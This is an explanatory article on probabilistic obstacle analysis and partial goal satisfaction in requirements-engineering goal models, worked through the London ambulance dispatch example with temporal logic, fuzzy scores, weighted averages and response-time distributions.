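# Probabilistic obstacle analysis and partly satisfied goals in goal models

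## What are goal models and obstacles, and why add numbers to them?

Probabilistic obstacle analysis is a method for estimating how often a planned system will meet its goals and which foreseeable problems will reduce that rate most. It belongs to requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, what it has to do and under what constraints. Analysts start from a goal model, a graph that breaks the system's high-level goals down into smaller ones. They then look for obstacles, which are conditions that could occur and make a goal fail, estimate how likely each one is, and compute the effect on the high-level goals.

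Emmanuel Letier, Antoine Cailliau and Axel van Lamsweerde developed the numerical part from 2004 on. The work began at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium as an extension of KAOS, an older, purely logical method. KAOS stands for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied" (van Lamsweerde and Letier, *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, 2003).

### The ambulance example

A goal is a statement of what a system should bring about or maintain. "System" covers the software together with the people and devices around it, so a goal can concern something that no program could deliver alone. Much of this literature works with a single example, an ambulance dispatching system that goes back to London's. In the version that Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013) use in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, the top goal is for an ambulance to be at the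 scene within 14 minutes of the report of an incident. They break it down like this:

- An ambulance is on the scene within 14 minutes of the report.
  - The service allocates an ambulance within 1 minute of the report.
  - The allocated ambulance is on the scene within 13 minutes of allocation.
    - The service mobilises the ambulance within 2 minutes of allocation.
      - It does so when the ambulance is on the road.
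      - It does so when the ambulance is at its station.
        - The order goes out by fax.
        - The order goes out by phone.
    - The mobilised ambulance is on the scene within 11 minutes of mobilisation.

Allocating an ambulance means picking the vehicle. Mobilising it means giving it a crew and directing it to the incident.

Each split in the list is an AND-refinement: the subgoals, taken together, are enough for the parent goal. The times show how this works. If allocation takes at most 1 minute and arrival follows within 13 minutes of it, then the ambulance arrives within 14 minutes of the report, and the 13 minutes divide again into 2 for mobilisation and 11 for the drive. Write SG₁ to SGₙ for the subgoals, G for the parent, Dom for the relevant facts about the world, and ⊨ for "logically implies". A complete refinement is then one for which

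{SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

Analysts also want the subgoals to be consistent with one another and, ideally, none to be superfluous. The fax and phone goals don't meet this last condition, because either message alone will mobilise a crew at its station. The second channel is needed only when the first breaks down.

An OR-refinement instead records alternative designs, any one of which would be enough for the parent goal, so that the analyst can compare them and pick one. For example, a dispatcher could allocate ambulances from the whole city or only from the geographic division where the incident happened. Van Lamsweerde and Letier noted in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000) that London originally allocated ambulances by division, that the computerised system which failed in 1992 dropped the practice, and that the redesigned system brought it back.

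Refinement stops when each remaining goal, called a leaf goal, can be assigned to a single component, meaning one person, device or program. The ambulance staff, for instance, are responsible for the 11-minute drive. Van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, calls a leaf goal a requirement if the new software is responsible for it and an expectation if a person or device outside the software is. Developers can build software to meet a requirement, but they generally cannot enforce an expectation, and many of the problems in the ambulance example involve expectations.

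The facts in Dom are domain properties, which are statements about the world that hold whatever the software does. Examples include physical laws and the fact that an ambulance can be allocated to at most one incident at a time. People can negotiate, weaken or give up a goal, but not a domain property.

### Goals in temporal logic

Analysts can leave goals in plain English, and often do. Where a goal is critical they can also write it in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol ◊ means "at some point from now on" and □ means "at every point from now on". A double arrow, as in C ⇒ T, means that at every moment when C holds, T holds as well. Most goals then fit one of two patterns. An Achieve goal has the form "if C, then sooner or later T":

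C ⇒ ◊T

A Maintain goal has the form "if C, then always G", where G now stands for some good condition:

C ⇒ □G

Either pattern can carry a deadline. The top goal of the ambulance model is an Achieve goal with a limit of 14 minutes:

IncidentReported ⇒ ◊≤14min AmbulanceOnScene

An example of the other kind is the goal that a mobilised ambulance should stay mobilised until it reaches the scene. A □ alone would require the ambulance to stay mobilised for one incident for ever, so van Lamsweerde uses a variant with the operator W ("unless"): AmbulanceMobilised ⇒ AmbulanceMobilised W AmbulanceOnScene.

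In this framework, a behaviour is one whole sequence of states that the system might pass through. The system satisfies a goal only if the goal holds in every behaviour the system can produce, so one possible behaviour with one late ambulance is enough to violate it. Goals of this sort are pass/fail and cannot be partly satisfied.

### Obstacles

First drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. Crews get lost, printers jam, people misread addresses, and a specification that ignores all this leads to software with no provision for it. Colin Potts introduced the idea of an obstacle in 1995, and looked for obstacles informally, by walking through scenarios of people using software. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (1998), in *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering*, brought the idea into KAOS, and their longer paper of 2000 gives the definition that later work builds on. A condition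 O is an obstacle to a goal G if it meets two conditions:

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

{O, Dom} ⊭ false

An obstacle O, together with the domain properties, implies that the goal fails, and O does not contradict the domain properties. The second condition excludes obstacles that cannot occur. Suppose a device must raise an alarm whenever it is running and its pressure is too low. An analyst might propose, as an obstacle, that the device is running and starting up at once, with low pressure and no alarm. This would violate the goal, but if the device can never be in both modes at once, the situation cannot arise and nobody needs to guard against it.

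The definition also supplies a recipe for finding obstacles. Take the goal that the service mobilises an allocated ambulance within 2 minutes:

AmbulanceAllocated ⇒ ◊≤2min AmbulanceMobilised

Begin by negating it. The goal fails if at some point the service has allocated an ambulance and, throughout the next 2 minutes, the ambulance is not mobilised:

◊(AmbulanceAllocated ∧ □≤2min ¬AmbulanceMobilised)

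This is already an obstacle, though not an informative one, since it amounts to "the goal fails". Next, look for a domain property that gives a necessary condition for mobilisation. One such property is that a crew must respond in order to be mobilised:

AmbulanceMobilised ⇒ CrewResponsive

Turned round, this means that if the crew is not responsive, the ambulance is not mobilised. So the analyst can replace "not mobilised" in the negated goal by "crew not responsive":

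◊(AmbulanceAllocated ∧ □≤2min ¬CrewResponsive)

The result describes a situation in which the service allocates an ambulance and its crew does not respond for 2 minutes. By the domain property just used, this situation implies that the goal fails. It is also consistent with what is known about the domain, because nothing there guarantees that crews always answer. The situation therefore meets both conditions for an obstacle.

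The same negated goal yields another obstacle for every other necessary condition. For example, the ambulance must be ready for its next mission, so "ambulance not ready" is also an obstacle. The analyst doesn't need a full list of domain properties beforehand, and can find more of them, and therefore more obstacles, by asking dispatchers and crews what must be true before an ambulance can set off.

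Obstacles can be refined into more specific obstacles, forming an obstacle tree. The root is the negation of a leaf goal, such as "the mobilised ambulance is not on the scene within 11 minutes". In the ambulance model, the root has three alternatives below it: the ambulance is lost, it is stuck in a traffic jam, or it has broken down. The ambulance is lost when it is outside the area its crew knows and its GPS is not working. The leaf obstacles are specific enough for someone to estimate directly how often they occur. An obstacle tree is similar to a fault tree, except that each obstacle tree is attached to a stated goal.

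Even this small tree does not fully meet the strict definition. A crew that gets lost for a minute may still arrive in time, so "lost" does not imply that the goal fails. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde acknowledge this for the same example, and their probabilistic definition requires only that an obstacle have some chance of making the goal fail.

Formally, an obstacle tree is complete if the domain properties guarantee the goal when none of the obstacles occurs. This test depends on the analyst having listed the right properties. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give an example based on a real aircraft incident. The software was to enable reverse thrust once the wheels were turning, on the assumption that a plane moving along the runway has turning wheels. The wheels may fail to turn because they are not out, because they are blocked, or because the plane is aquaplaning. These three obstacles form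 a complete set only if it is a known fact that nothing else can stop the wheels from turning. An analyst who had never thought of aquaplaning could have a tree that passed the test and still failed to anticipate the accident.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tested the method mainly on the London system. They reconstructed a goal model from the official inquiry into the failures of October and November 1992, derived obstacles for its leaf goals, and compared them with what had happened. The obstacles included the problems that occurred in both failures, such as an ambulance crew taking a mobilisation order meant for another ambulance, and many more that could have occurred but did not. This is decent evidence that the method finds the right kind of problem. It is weaker evidence that analysts would have foreseen the failures, because Van Lamsweerde and Letier built the model afterwards, from the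 report that described them.

### The missing step

A list of obstacles that includes every problem that happened and many that did not is long, so somebody has to decide which ones deserve money and effort. Obstacle analysis therefore has three steps: identify the obstacles, assess how likely and how severe each one is, and resolve those that matter. Later papers trace this cycle to the work of 1998 and 2000, but the process diagram in the 2000 paper shows only identification and resolution. In that paper, van Lamsweerde and Letier say that the response to an obstacle should depend on its likelihood, on how many goals it obstructs and on the priority of those goals, but they leave the necessary risk analysis "outside the scope of this paper". Their 2003 paper makes assessing likelihood part of the resolution step but gives no procedure for it. Ten years later, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde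 still found that "no systematic techniques are available to date" for assessment.

The gap affected the other two steps as well. Identification can go on almost indefinitely. Van Lamsweerde and Letier say it can end when the remaining obstacles are acceptable, but deciding that means judging their likelihood and severity. Resolution means adding countermeasures, such as an audible signal for crews who overlook an order on their screen, and choosing sensibly among countermeasures depends on how much trouble each would prevent.

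Analysts could instead use verbal scales running from "unlikely" to "very likely". These are quick but rough, and they make it easy to confuse two different questions, such as how often the GPS fails in a mobilised ambulance and how often the ambulance gets lost when the GPS has failed. A crew that knows the streets may rarely get lost even without a working GPS.

### Fourteen minutes in 95% of cases

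The goals in the models also differed from the targets that real services had to meet. Under ORCON, the official standard for ambulance response, an ambulance had to be on the scene within 14 minutes in 95% of cases. Van Lamsweerde and Letier cite ORCON in their 2000 paper as the source of a goal that allows 3 minutes for mobilisation and requires an ambulance that can arrive within another 11. The times add up to 14 minutes, but the goal omits the 95%. Its definition begins "For every responded call", and the formula beneath it also covers all calls.

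A pass/fail goal cannot represent partial satisfaction. For example, a service that reaches 96 of every 100 incidents in time complies with the standard but violates the goal, and the model does not distinguish it from a service that is late every time.

Rewriting the goal within the same logic does not help much. The analyst could extend the deadline until every ambulance meets it, but reaching all calls within, say, 40 minutes is a different goal from reaching nearly all of them within 14. The analyst could also add an exception, as van Lamsweerde and Letier do when they weaken the goal so that a mobilised ambulance must reach the scene provided it does not break down on the way. But that exception allows any number of late arrivals from one named cause, while the standard allows lateness from any cause in 5% of cases.

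Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, had already argued that systems in general cannot satisfy goals about safety, security, performance or usability in an absolute, clear-cut sense, and they were the first of this group to put numbers on the degree of satisfaction. A simpler solution for percentage standards came later. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, describes the goals to be supported as ones that hold "in at least X% of cases", and observes that the existing framework had fixed X at 100 for every goal. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde instead give each goal its own required satisfaction rate, the lowest acceptable share of cases in which the goal holds. For the ambulance goal, this rate is 0.95. A pass/fail goal is the special case in which the rate is 1.

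## What can it mean for a goal to be partly satisfied?

The 0.95 in the ambulance standard is a share of cases. Other researchers use partial satisfaction to mean how late a single ambulance was, how strong the evidence is that ambulances will be on time, or how well a design scores on a list of criteria. Most of them also write the result as a number between 0 and 1, so a 0.7 in one goal model may measure something different from a 0.7 in another.

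Cossentino, Sabatucci and Mylopoulos (2024), in *Reasoning with Partial Satisfaction in Goal Models*, describe a proposal by Feng-Lin Li and colleagues that distinguishes three measures of partial satisfaction. Take the requirement that an ambulance be at the scene within 15 minutes of an emergency call. Universality is the percentage of calls for which this happens. Gradability is the degree to which it happens, for instance how close the ambulance is to the scene after 15 minutes. Social agreement is the percentage of stakeholders who think the service satisfies the requirement. These measures can differ widely. For example, a service might reach nearly every call in time while most residents believe it is always late. The wider literature contains several more measures.

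### The share of cases

A probabilistic goal is one with a required satisfaction rate. Its degree of satisfaction is the share of cases that meet it, which is Li's universality. Each case still either passes or fails. Letier and van Lamsweerde give a second example, in which a mine should not be flooded for more than 1 working shift in 1,000, so the required satisfaction rate is 0.999.

The analyst has to decide what counts as one case. Ten minutes of flooding make a whole shift count as a failure if each case is a shift, but they make very little difference if each case is a minute.

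### Closeness to the target

A different approach is to grade each case by how close it came to meeting the goal. The usual tool is a fuzzy set, which has a membership function that assigns each thing a number from 0 (not in the set) to 1 (fully in it). For the set of "timely" ambulances, an analyst might choose a function that is 1 for any arrival up to 14 minutes and then falls in a straight line to 0 at 20 minutes. An ambulance that takes 17 minutes is then timely to degree 0.5, and one that takes 14 minutes and 10 seconds is timely to degree 0.97.

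Baresi, Pasquale and Spoletini, in *Fuzzy Goals for Requirements-driven Adaptation*, extended KAOS in this way for self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour while they run. They keep pass/fail goals, which they call crisp, and add fuzzy goals. In their laundry example, finishing a wash slightly later than programmed is only a "weak" violation, which the system may tolerate. The laundry also has two conflicting goals, to use little energy and to leave few dirty clothes waiting. With a measure of how far each goal is from its target, the software can satisfy the less important one less fully in order to better satisfy the other.

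Fuzzy degrees of satisfaction need a rule for combining goals joined by "and". Baresi and colleagues offer two, the minimum and the product, and let the choice depend on the application. Suppose the allocation goal is satisfied to degree 0.9 and the drive goal to degree 0.8. The minimum gives 0.8 and the product gives 0.72. Under the product rule, an analyst who splits a goal into more subgoals can lower its score without any change in the service. Their language also has looser versions of the temporal operators, such as "within around t". One of them, "always except at most some x cases", counts exceptions, so it is closer to measuring how often a goal is met than how narrowly it is missed.

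*RELAX* (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) expresses fuzzy requirements in structured English. The engineer begins with ordinary statements of what the system SHALL do and decides which of them must always hold. The others can then take phrases such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE or AS MANY AS POSSIBLE, together with a list of the conditions that might make strict compliance impossible and the sensors that can detect them. For example, a requirement might say "An ambulance SHALL be at the scene AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE AFTER the report." The membership function for this phrase is 1 at zero delay and falls continuously without ever reaching 0, so the requirement no longer has a deadline. Arriving in eight minutes satisfies it more than arriving in thirteen, and arriving in forty still satisfies it to some degree. *RELAX* fixes only the general shape of the curve, so somebody still has to choose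 how steeply it falls.

They also explain that they did not use probabilities because a probability distribution over arrival times gives the chance that an ambulance will arrive by a given minute, but does not determine whether that minute is early enough. Fuzzy membership is meant to do that.

Closeness also depends on what the analyst measures. An ambulance that is stuck behind a lorry one street from the scene after 14 minutes is very close in distance, but very far off in time if the lorry stays there for an hour.

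### Evidence for and against

Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues use "partial" to describe the evidence about a goal. They give each goal two values, one for the evidence that it is satisfied and one for the evidence that it is denied, and each value can be full, partial or none. This replaced their simpler scheme, in which every goal is either satisfied or denied. In an AND-refinement, the parent goal takes the weakest evidence of satisfaction and the strongest evidence of denial among its subgoals.

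Because the scheme keeps the two values separate, a goal can have evidence both for and against it. For example, if the goal is for a mobilised ambulance to reach the scene within 11 minutes, new route-finding software may count as partial evidence for it, and heavy traffic in the city centre as partial evidence against it. The model records both, so the conflict stays visible.

Giorgini, Nicchiarelli and colleagues (2003) added a numerical version and showed that their algorithms are sound and complete, meaning they derive all the values that follow from the rules and no others. They also ran the algorithms on a goal model for a US car manufacturer. Sebastiani, Giorgini and Mylopoulos worked on the reverse problem of finding values for the lowest goals that would satisfy the top ones. This work guarantees only that the later steps follow from the first estimates of evidence, not that those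 estimates are correct.

Partial evidence that ambulances are always on time is different from evidence that they are partly on time. In the first case, the goal itself may be pass/fail, and the analyst is unsure whether it is met.

### Satisficed goals and weighted averages

The NFR (non-functional requirements) framework, from which Giorgini's work descends, deals with soft goals, which have no clear-cut test of success, such as "fast intervention". Analysts call a soft goal "satisficed" if a design meets it well enough, and otherwise "denied", "conflicting" or "undetermined". "Satisfice" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for settling on something good enough.

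Letier and van Lamsweerde illustrate the framework with two options for an ambulance service. Fast intervention depends on fast mobilisation and close mobilisation (sending an ambulance near the scene), and each of these depends on two further soft goals. The signs below are contributions, from very negative to very positive, and the numbers are scores an analyst might use instead.

| Soft goal | Part of | Option A | Option B |
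|---|---|---|---|
| Fast call taking | Fast mobilisation | −− (0.1) | ++ (0.7) |
| Fast allocation | Fast mobilisation | ++ (0.7) | −− (0.1) |
| Accurate allocation | Close mobilisation | + (0.5) | ++ (0.7) |
| Ambulance availability | Close mobilisation | − (0.3) | + (0.5) |

*Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options*, by van Lamsweerde, gives rules for passing labels upwards. Roughly, a parent is satisficed if all its subgoals are, and a mixture of satisficed and denied subgoals leaves it undetermined unless the analyst adds further knowledge. Under these rules, fast mobilisation in the table is undetermined for both options, while close mobilisation is undetermined for A and satisficed for B. Fast intervention, at the top, is undetermined for both, so the labels do not separate the two options, although B looks better on three of the four criteria. Van Lamsweerde also found with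 a meeting scheduler that labels quickly become inconclusive as they are passed upwards.

A weighted average always produces a total score. Letier and van Lamsweerde suggest weights of 3 for fast mobilisation and 5 for close mobilisation. If the subgoals below them count equally, A scores 0.4 on both goals, and B scores 0.4 on fast mobilisation and 0.6 on close mobilisation. The totals are 0.40 for A and (3 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6) / 8 = 0.53 for B. Many organisations choose between designs this way, and developers' rubrics for scoring AI agents often have the same form.

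An average lets a good score on one subgoal make up for a bad score on another. That is reasonable for preferences, such as trading cost against comfort, but it fits an AND-refinement badly. With weights of 0.2 for allocation, 0.3 for mobilisation and 0.5 for the drive, a service that allocates and mobilises perfectly but whose ambulances never reach anyone scores 0.5.

### Progress and remaining effort

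A goal can also be partly satisfied because work on it is unfinished. *Towards reasoning with partial goal satisfaction in intelligent agents* (van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith, 2012) uses this sense for software agents, which are programs that choose their own plans for reaching a goal. According to Cossentino and colleagues, the paper's framework uses functions that measure progress towards a goal, and mentions several candidates without settling on one. The choice of function affects the result. If an ambulance is halfway along its route, its progress is one half by distance but two thirds by completed subgoals, since allocation and mobilisation are done and only the drive remains. Progress can be high by either measure just before the ambulance breaks down.

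Cossentino and colleagues propose measuring how far a goal is from full satisfaction by the effort still needed to get there. In their example of a forest fire, crews have to evacuate and cordon off an area and may have secured only the schools and shops so far. Effort can be compared across unlike goals. An unbuilt stretch of road and the lighting still to be installed along it have no common unit, but both take work. The measure suits goals that people can still complete, but not a goal such as getting an ambulance to the scene within 14 minutes once that time has passed.

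### Two services that each miss 5% of calls

Suppose two ambulance services each receive 100 calls and reach 95 of them within 14 minutes. In the first, the other five ambulances arrive ten seconds late because the drive took slightly too long. In the second, the mobilisation orders for the other five calls are lost, so the ambulances never leave their stations. The table uses the membership function and weights given above, and each subgoal's score is the share of cases in which it holds.

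| Measure | Five arrive ten seconds late | Five never arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls reached in time | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Closeness, averaged over all calls | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Closeness, worst call (minimum rule) | 0.97 | 0 |
| Evidence on "every call is reached in time" | full evidence of denial | full evidence of denial |
| Weighted average of subgoal scores | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| "Fast intervention" is satisficed | yes, if ten seconds are tolerable | depends on what the analyst thinks good enough |
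| Progress of the five missed calls at 14 minutes | nearly complete | allocation only |

The two services score the same on the share of cases, which is a serious defect in that measure if the five patients matter. Their closeness scores differ, but only by about 0.05 when averaged over all calls. Under the minimum rule, the difference is almost as large as it can be.

The weighted average ranks the two services the wrong way round. The service that runs late fails in the drive, which has a weight of 0.5, so its total is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975. The other fails in mobilisation, which has a weight of 0.3, and every ambulance that set out arrived on time, so its total is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 = 0.985. Different weights could reverse the order, but no choice of weights would make the average depend on whether an ambulance eventually came, because none of the three subgoals is about that.

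An analyst can still measure satisfaction as a share of cases and fix this weakness by adding a second goal. If an ambulance must also reach 99.9% of calls within 30 minutes, the late service meets that goal but the other one doesn't.

### The objection to subjective scores

Letier and van Lamsweerde developed their own method because they distrusted scores like those in the options table. Suppose an analyst states that "fast intervention" is satisfied to degree 0.7. Nothing in the ambulance service corresponds to this figure, so it is unclear what it means or where it should come from. Usually stakeholders are expected to supply the scores and weights, either directly or by comparing criteria in pairs. Letier and van Lamsweerde think pairs are better, because a weight in an average is a rate of exchange between criteria, and because an analyst can check a set of pairwise answers for consistency.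 But consistent answers can still be wrong, and even after the system has gone into service, nobody can check whether the weights of fast and close mobilisation are really 3 and 5.

An estimate that 95% of ambulances will arrive within 14 minutes may be just as much of a guess when someone makes it, but the service's records will later show whether it was right.

Letier and van Lamsweerde count fuzzy-logic values among the subjective scores. I think this is only partly true for fuzzy goals with a measured input. We can check in a log that an ambulance took 14 minutes and 10 seconds, but not that this arrival deserves a score of 0.97 rather than 0.5.

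The best reply is that subjective scores take little effort and are usually enough for early decisions. At that stage there may be several candidate designs and nothing to measure, and a probabilistic model of each would take a lot of work. Van Lamsweerde himself grants that qualitative labels are a "quick and cheap means for rough evaluation" early in a project. He adds that setting numerical scores consistently across the options matters more than the accuracy of any single score, since the purpose is to compare.

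His meeting scheduler gives this reply some support. The software has to find out when people are free, and it can ask them by email, read their electronic diaries or assume default hours. Rough scores on four weighted criteria gave totals of 0.73, 0.55 and 0.46. Van Lamsweerde then replaced the rough scores with ones derived from estimated quantities, such as the number of days needed to collect the answers:

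score = 1 − |ideal value − estimated value| / maximum acceptable value

The new totals were 0.74, 0.55 and 0.45, with email still first. This is one worked example, though, and the same person chose both sets of numbers. The ranking also depends on the weights, which remained a matter of judgement. Swapping the weights for accuracy (0.5) and speed (0.3) makes email and the electronic diaries tie at 0.66.

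The example also mixes two meanings of partial satisfaction. Van Lamsweerde defines a score as the percentage of cases in which an option satisfies a soft goal, but his formula measures how close the option comes to the ideal. One soft goal sets a limit of 4 interactions with each participant and an ideal of 0. Email needs 2 on average, so it scores 0.5. If every participant had exactly 2 interactions, email would stay within the limit in 100% of cases and still score 0.5.

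### Do the techniques agree with one another?

If subjective scores are good enough for ranking designs, different ways of processing them should produce similar rankings. Horkoff and Yu surveyed the available techniques in *Analyzing Goal Models* and found that some produce labels, some numbers and some a plain yes or no. When a goal receives both positive and negative contributions, some techniques keep the two apart (as Giorgini and colleagues do), some apply fixed rules, and some ask a person to decide.

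In 2013 Horkoff and Yu published a test of how much such choices matter. They compared the results of seven similar procedures, implemented in three tools, on three sample goal models. The tools were jUCMNav, OpenOME and one from the Tropos project. Deb and Chaki (2019), in *AFSCR*, note that OpenOME offers only qualitative analysis, while the other two can also produce numbers. How much the results varied depended on the structure of the model, and the differences could lead to different recommendations about which design to choose. Horkoff and Yu concluded that analysts should treat the techniques only as heuristics for decisions. They put more emphasis on other benefits of running an analysis, which can improve the model, teach people about the domain and help them communicate.

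The test covered only three models and used procedures from the NFR tradition, so it has little bearing on satisfaction measured as a share of cases. It also compared the procedures only with one another, not with a finished system that could show which was right. Still, it weakens the claim that scores that take little effort to produce are reliable enough for ranking. An analyst whose preferred design ranks first under one procedure should at least check whether it also ranks first under another.

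## How is satisfaction computed from measured quantities such as response time?

Letier and van Lamsweerde's 2004 method uses quantities that an ambulance service can time or count, rather than scores. The analyst attaches these quantities to goals, writes equations that link each goal's quantities to those of its subgoals, and estimates how the quantities at the bottom of the model vary from call to call. The equations then give the distribution of response times at the top of the model, and from it the share of calls that ambulances reach in time.

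The numbers form a layer separate from the goal definitions, so a team can draw the goal model first and add numbers later, or change a target without rewriting the goal.

### Quality variables and objective functions

A quality variable is a measurable random quantity attached to a goal. Its definition has to include the set of cases over which it varies. The top ambulance goal has two quality variables, both defined over all reported incidents. ResponseTime is the time from the first report of an incident to the arrival of the first ambulance. IncidentDropped is true if no ambulance ever arrives. Using both variables separates late ambulances from ones that never arrive.

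An objective function is a number calculated from quality variables that the design should make as large, or as small, as possible. It has a target, and the analyst can also record the value that the current system achieves. Letier and van Lamsweerde give the top ambulance goal two objective functions, both to be maximised:

| Objective function | Definition | Target | Current system |
|---|---|---|---|
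| 8-minute rate | P(ResponseTime ≤ 8 min) | 50% | 35% |
| 14-minute rate | P(ResponseTime ≤ 14 min) | 95% | 80% |

The targets come from the government standards of 1992. An analyst could have minimised the average response time instead, but this might favour a different design. For example, if a service reaches half its calls in 4 minutes and the other half in 20, its average is 12 minutes, but it misses the 14-minute limit on half its calls.

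To find quality variables, the analyst picks out each condition in a goal's wording. Suppose a goal requires the service to mobilise an ambulance within 3 minutes, send it to the right place, and choose one that is less than 11 minutes away. This goal yields four variables: whether the service mobilises an ambulance, how long mobilisation takes, whether the destination is wrong, and how many minutes' drive away the ambulance is.

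"Wrong destination" could also be the name of an obstacle, but Letier and van Lamsweerde distinguish obstacles from quality variables. Analysts look for obstacles to find out what might go wrong, and use quality variables to work out how much it might go wrong.

The set of cases for a subgoal depends on what its parent goal is about. In a mine, an alarm should sound if and only if the water is too high. A missed alarm endangers miners, so its cases are the times the water reaches the critical level, and the target is at most 1 failure in 10,000 of these. A false alarm loses the mine a shift of work, so its cases are 8-hour shifts, and the target is at most 1 failure in 1,000 shifts. The two rates cannot be compared directly because they are measured over different kinds of cases.

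Analysts who use temporal logic can write a target into the formula as well, with a probability operator Pr:

IncidentReported ⇒ Pr≥0.95 (◊≤14min AmbulanceOnScene)

Read literally, this formula is stricter than the official standard, because it requires a 95% chance of a timely response at every moment when someone reports an incident. A service that reaches 99% of calls in time at night and 93% in the rush hour might meet the standard overall, but it would violate the formula every rush hour. Letier and van Lamsweerde do not use such formulas in their calculations. Programs that check these formulas need a detailed operational model of the software and its surroundings, and in 2004 there was no systematic way to build one.

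### Refinement equations

A refinement equation relates the quality variables of a goal to those of its subgoals. The top ambulance goal has two:

ResponseTime = MobilisationTime + Distance + Delay

IncidentDropped = NoneMobilised or WrongDestination or FailsToArrive

Distance is the expected driving time from the ambulance to the incident, and Delay is the difference between the actual and expected driving times. Each equation is specific to one refinement, so an alternative design needs its own equations.

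Countermeasures change the equations too. Suppose the service adds a goal to detect that an ambulance has failed to arrive and to send another. An incident is then dropped for this reason only if the first ambulance fails and the recovery fails as well. If the recovery succeeds, the response includes the time needed to detect the failure and a second round of mobilising and driving:

ResponseTime = 2 × (MobilisationTime + Distance + Delay) + DetectionTime

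The factor of 2 is a simplification. It makes the second ambulance take as long as the first would have taken, although the second may start nearer or farther away.

Some relationships do not reduce to a sum or an "or". The distance to the nearest ambulance depends on how many are free and on whether the dispatcher knows it. For a square town whose sides are L minutes long, Letier and van Lamsweerde use

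P(Distance ≤ x) = 1 − (1 − x²/L²)^(n(1 − u))

where n is the number of ambulances that are really available and u is the probability that the records wrongly show an available ambulance as unavailable. The fraction x²/L² is the share of the town within reach, so the expression in brackets is the chance that one given ambulance is too far away, and the power gives the chance that all of them are. With L = 40 minutes and 20 free ambulances, the chance of finding one within 8 minutes is 56%. If the records hide 10% of the free ambulances, it falls to 52%. The equation thus turns a clerical error rate into longer drives.

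### Combining the distributions

The next step is to calculate how a sum such as ResponseTime varies when its parts vary. Let f₁ and f₂ be the probability densities of two independent delays, meaning functions that show how likely each length of delay is. The density of their sum is then the convolution

f₀(x) = ∫₀ˣ f₁(t) f₂(x − t) dt

If the first delay takes time t, the second must take x − t for the total to be x. The formula multiplies the two densities for each possible t and adds up the results. The limits 0 and x are right for delays that cannot be negative. However, one of the paper's examples is a normally distributed driving delay with a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 30 seconds. This distribution gives a negative delay in more than a third of cases, so the integral for it has to run over all values.

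The same calculation with a few whole numbers needs no integral. Suppose mobilisation takes 2 minutes in 70% of cases and 4 minutes in 30%, while the drive takes 5 minutes in 50% of cases, 9 minutes in 40% and 12 minutes in 10%. If the two are independent, the possible totals and their probabilities are:

| | Drive takes 5 min | Drive takes 9 min | Drive takes 12 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation takes 2 min | 7 min: 0.35 | 11 min: 0.28 | 14 min: 0.07 |
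| Mobilisation takes 4 min | 9 min: 0.15 | 13 min: 0.12 | 16 min: 0.03 |

Only the 7-minute total is within 8 minutes, so the 8-minute rate is 35%. Every total except the 16-minute one is within 14 minutes, so the 14-minute rate is 97%.

Fixed limits for each stage would give a much lower satisfaction rate. If mobilisation may take at most 3 minutes and the drive at most 11, both stages meet their limits in only 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of cases. In another 34%, one stage exceeds its limit but the other is quick enough to make up for it. The main advantage of carrying whole distributions up the model, instead of a pass rate for each subgoal, is that these cases count as satisfied.

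Yes/no variables follow the rules used for fault trees. If two failures are independent and have probabilities p and q, both happen with probability pq, and at least one happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose that for 1% of incidents the service mobilises nobody, for 2% the ambulance goes to the wrong place and for 3% it fails to arrive. The share of dropped incidents is then

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 5.9%

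If the service can recover from nine in ten failures to arrive, the last factor becomes 0.997 and the share of dropped incidents falls to 3.3%. But the 14-minute rate does not improve. The quickest response in the table takes 7 minutes, so a recovered response takes at least 14 minutes plus the time to notice the failure.

Dropped incidents have no response time, so a rate calculated from response times alone leaves them out. The 97% above applies only to incidents in which nothing goes wrong. The share of all reported incidents that get a response within 14 minutes is 0.941 × 0.97 = 91%, which is below the target.

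All these sums require the variables to be independent. Letier and van Lamsweerde assume that the leaf variables are independent, and ask the analyst to refine any that are not until the assumption is reasonable. Two variables higher in the model may depend on each other because they share a leaf variable. In that case, the analyst substitutes their equations into the parent's equation until each leaf variable appears only once, which produces the factor of 2 in the recovery equation. Looking for shared variables can expose design faults, such as a mine pump and its backup alarm relying on the same water sensor.

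### Three ways to dispatch ambulances

Letier and van Lamsweerde applied the method to London's old paper-based ambulance dispatch system and two automated alternatives. All three systems have 300 ambulances. The first alternative automates call taking and allocation but still mobilises crews by radio. The second also automates mobilisation, which makes it faster, but dispatchers no longer speak to crews and so take longer to notice when mobilisation fails.

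| | Paper-based | Automated allocation | Automated allocation and mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean call-taking time | 60 s | 50 s | 50 s |
| Mean allocation time | 60 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Mean allocation error, as driving time | 90 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Mean mobilisation time | 80 s | 80 s | 50 s |
| Mean time to detect a failed mobilisation | 2 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| **8-minute rate** | 30% | 47% | 52% |
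| **14-minute rate** | 84% | 93% | 95% |

Only the fully automated system reaches both targets, although most of the improvement comes from automating call taking and allocation. This follows largely from the inputs, in which automating those steps cuts the average response time by 100 seconds and automating mobilisation as well cuts it by only another 30.

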